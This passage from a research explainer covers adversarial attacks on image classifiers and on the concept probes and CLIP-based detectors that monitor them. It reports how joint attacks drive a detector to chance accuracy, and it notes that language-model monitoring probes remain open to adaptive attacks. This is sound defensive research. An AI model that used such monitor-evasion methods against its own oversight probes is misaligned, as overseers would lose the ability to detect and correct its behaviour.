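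Dankworth and colleagues describe this as a reduced search space and hypothesise that it will make attacks more efficient. However, a gradient attack searches over pixels, and the number of pixels and the budget are unchanged. Fewer images now count as successes, which usually makes one harder to find. If one candidate image in 1,000 changes the label, and a quarter of those keep both concepts, a random search needs 1,000 tries on average to change the label and 4,000 to change it while keeping both concepts.

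An older study used a similar subset argument to reach almost the opposite conclusion. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) added a small network that reads a classifier's activations and detects attacked images. They reasoned that only a small subset of the inputs that fool the classifier also fool the detector, so the combined system is harder to fool.

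A smaller target could speed up a search that works backwards from the outputs. Each linear probe divides its layer's activation space in two, and the paper's appendix sketches how to trace the matching region back through the network, cutting it down at each probe. The cuts take little computation, but tracing a region back through a layer may take a lot, because units that set negative values to zero can split the region into many pieces. Just 20 such units have about a million on-off patterns. Experiments are needed to determine whether the cuts save more time than the splitting adds.

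The 2025 paper reports no experiments, only plans for tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet. It also warns that retraining a network on the attacked images could spoil the attached concept outputs. A follow-up by Dankworth and colleagues in October 2026 is about using such attacks to remove shortcuts, which are misleading cues that a network has learned to rely on.

### Checking concept rules with CLIP

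Researchers can also take concepts from CLIP instead of training a probe for each one. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, 2024) fitted a map from a ResNet18's activations to CLIP's image representations, then compared the mapped activations with captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". This let them test rules such as "if the label is truck, wheels score higher than ears".

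For each rule and a box-shaped region of activations, a solver either proved that the rule held throughout the box or found the worst violation. The rules held only in small regions. For trucks and cars, three boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained a single point. Some violations may involve activations that no image could produce, whereas an attack on pixels always ends with a real input.

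Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same networks to study attacks on the label. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the ResNet18's accuracy to zero. They attributed 93% of the errors to the layers that produce the activations, because the label CLIP gave using those activations differed from the one it gave using the image directly. This is unsurprising because the only later stage is a fixed linear layer, so an attack can make a correct label wrong only by changing the activations.

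The concept comparisons are more informative. When an attack made the network misclassify an image as a truck, most of the comparisons expected of a truck, such as "wheels" scoring above an animal feature, still held. This was because the attack had changed the concept scores along with the label. A monitor that checked only those comparisons would miss many ordinary attacks.

Hu and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses all 324 comparisons between pairs of concepts. It checks whether an image's pattern looks more like those of clean or attacked images with the same label. It caught 68% of the PGD images but also flagged 21% of the clean ones. If one image in 100 were an attack, about 97% of the detector's alarms would be false. Hu and colleagues didn't include an attack aimed at the comparisons.

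Dankworth and colleagues object that CLIP may not distinguish precisely between similar concepts, such as "circle" and "octagon". Training probes on pictures avoids relying on words but brings back the problem of context.

### Attacking the probe itself

A probe that survives an attack on the label can still be easy to fool directly. Under an L-infinity budget, a direct attack moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers the probe's score, while an attack on the label moves it in the direction that lowers the label's score. Suppose those directions agree for 52% of the pixel values, and agreement is unrelated to how much each value affects the probe. The other 48% then cancel most of the effect, so if the gradients stay roughly constant, the attack on the label lowers the probe's score by only about 4% as much as a direct attack with the same budget. If the attack on the label lowers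 the score by 0.2, a direct attack would lower it by about 5.

Metzen and colleagues' experiment shows how large the difference can be, although their detector was trained to detect attacks rather than a human concept. On CIFAR-10, it was over 80% accurate against attacks that targeted only the classifier and cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. They then attacked both models at once, giving the classifier's gradient signs a weight of 0.7 and the detector's 0.3. The detector's accuracy fell close to 50%, the level of guessing, while the classifier's stayed below 30%. These attacks changed no pixel value by more than one brightness level out of 255. Training the detector on such attacks raised its accuracy above 70% for every weighting they tried.

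The same caution applies to probes that monitor language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

A fair test would attack the label alone, the probe alone and both together, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. If the attacker can fool the network and a "striped" probe separately but not together, the network may link stripes closely to the label "zebra", or the probe may be detecting zebras rather than stripes. Repeating the test on striped shirts and curtains, with a probe trained without zebra images, would help distinguish these explanations.
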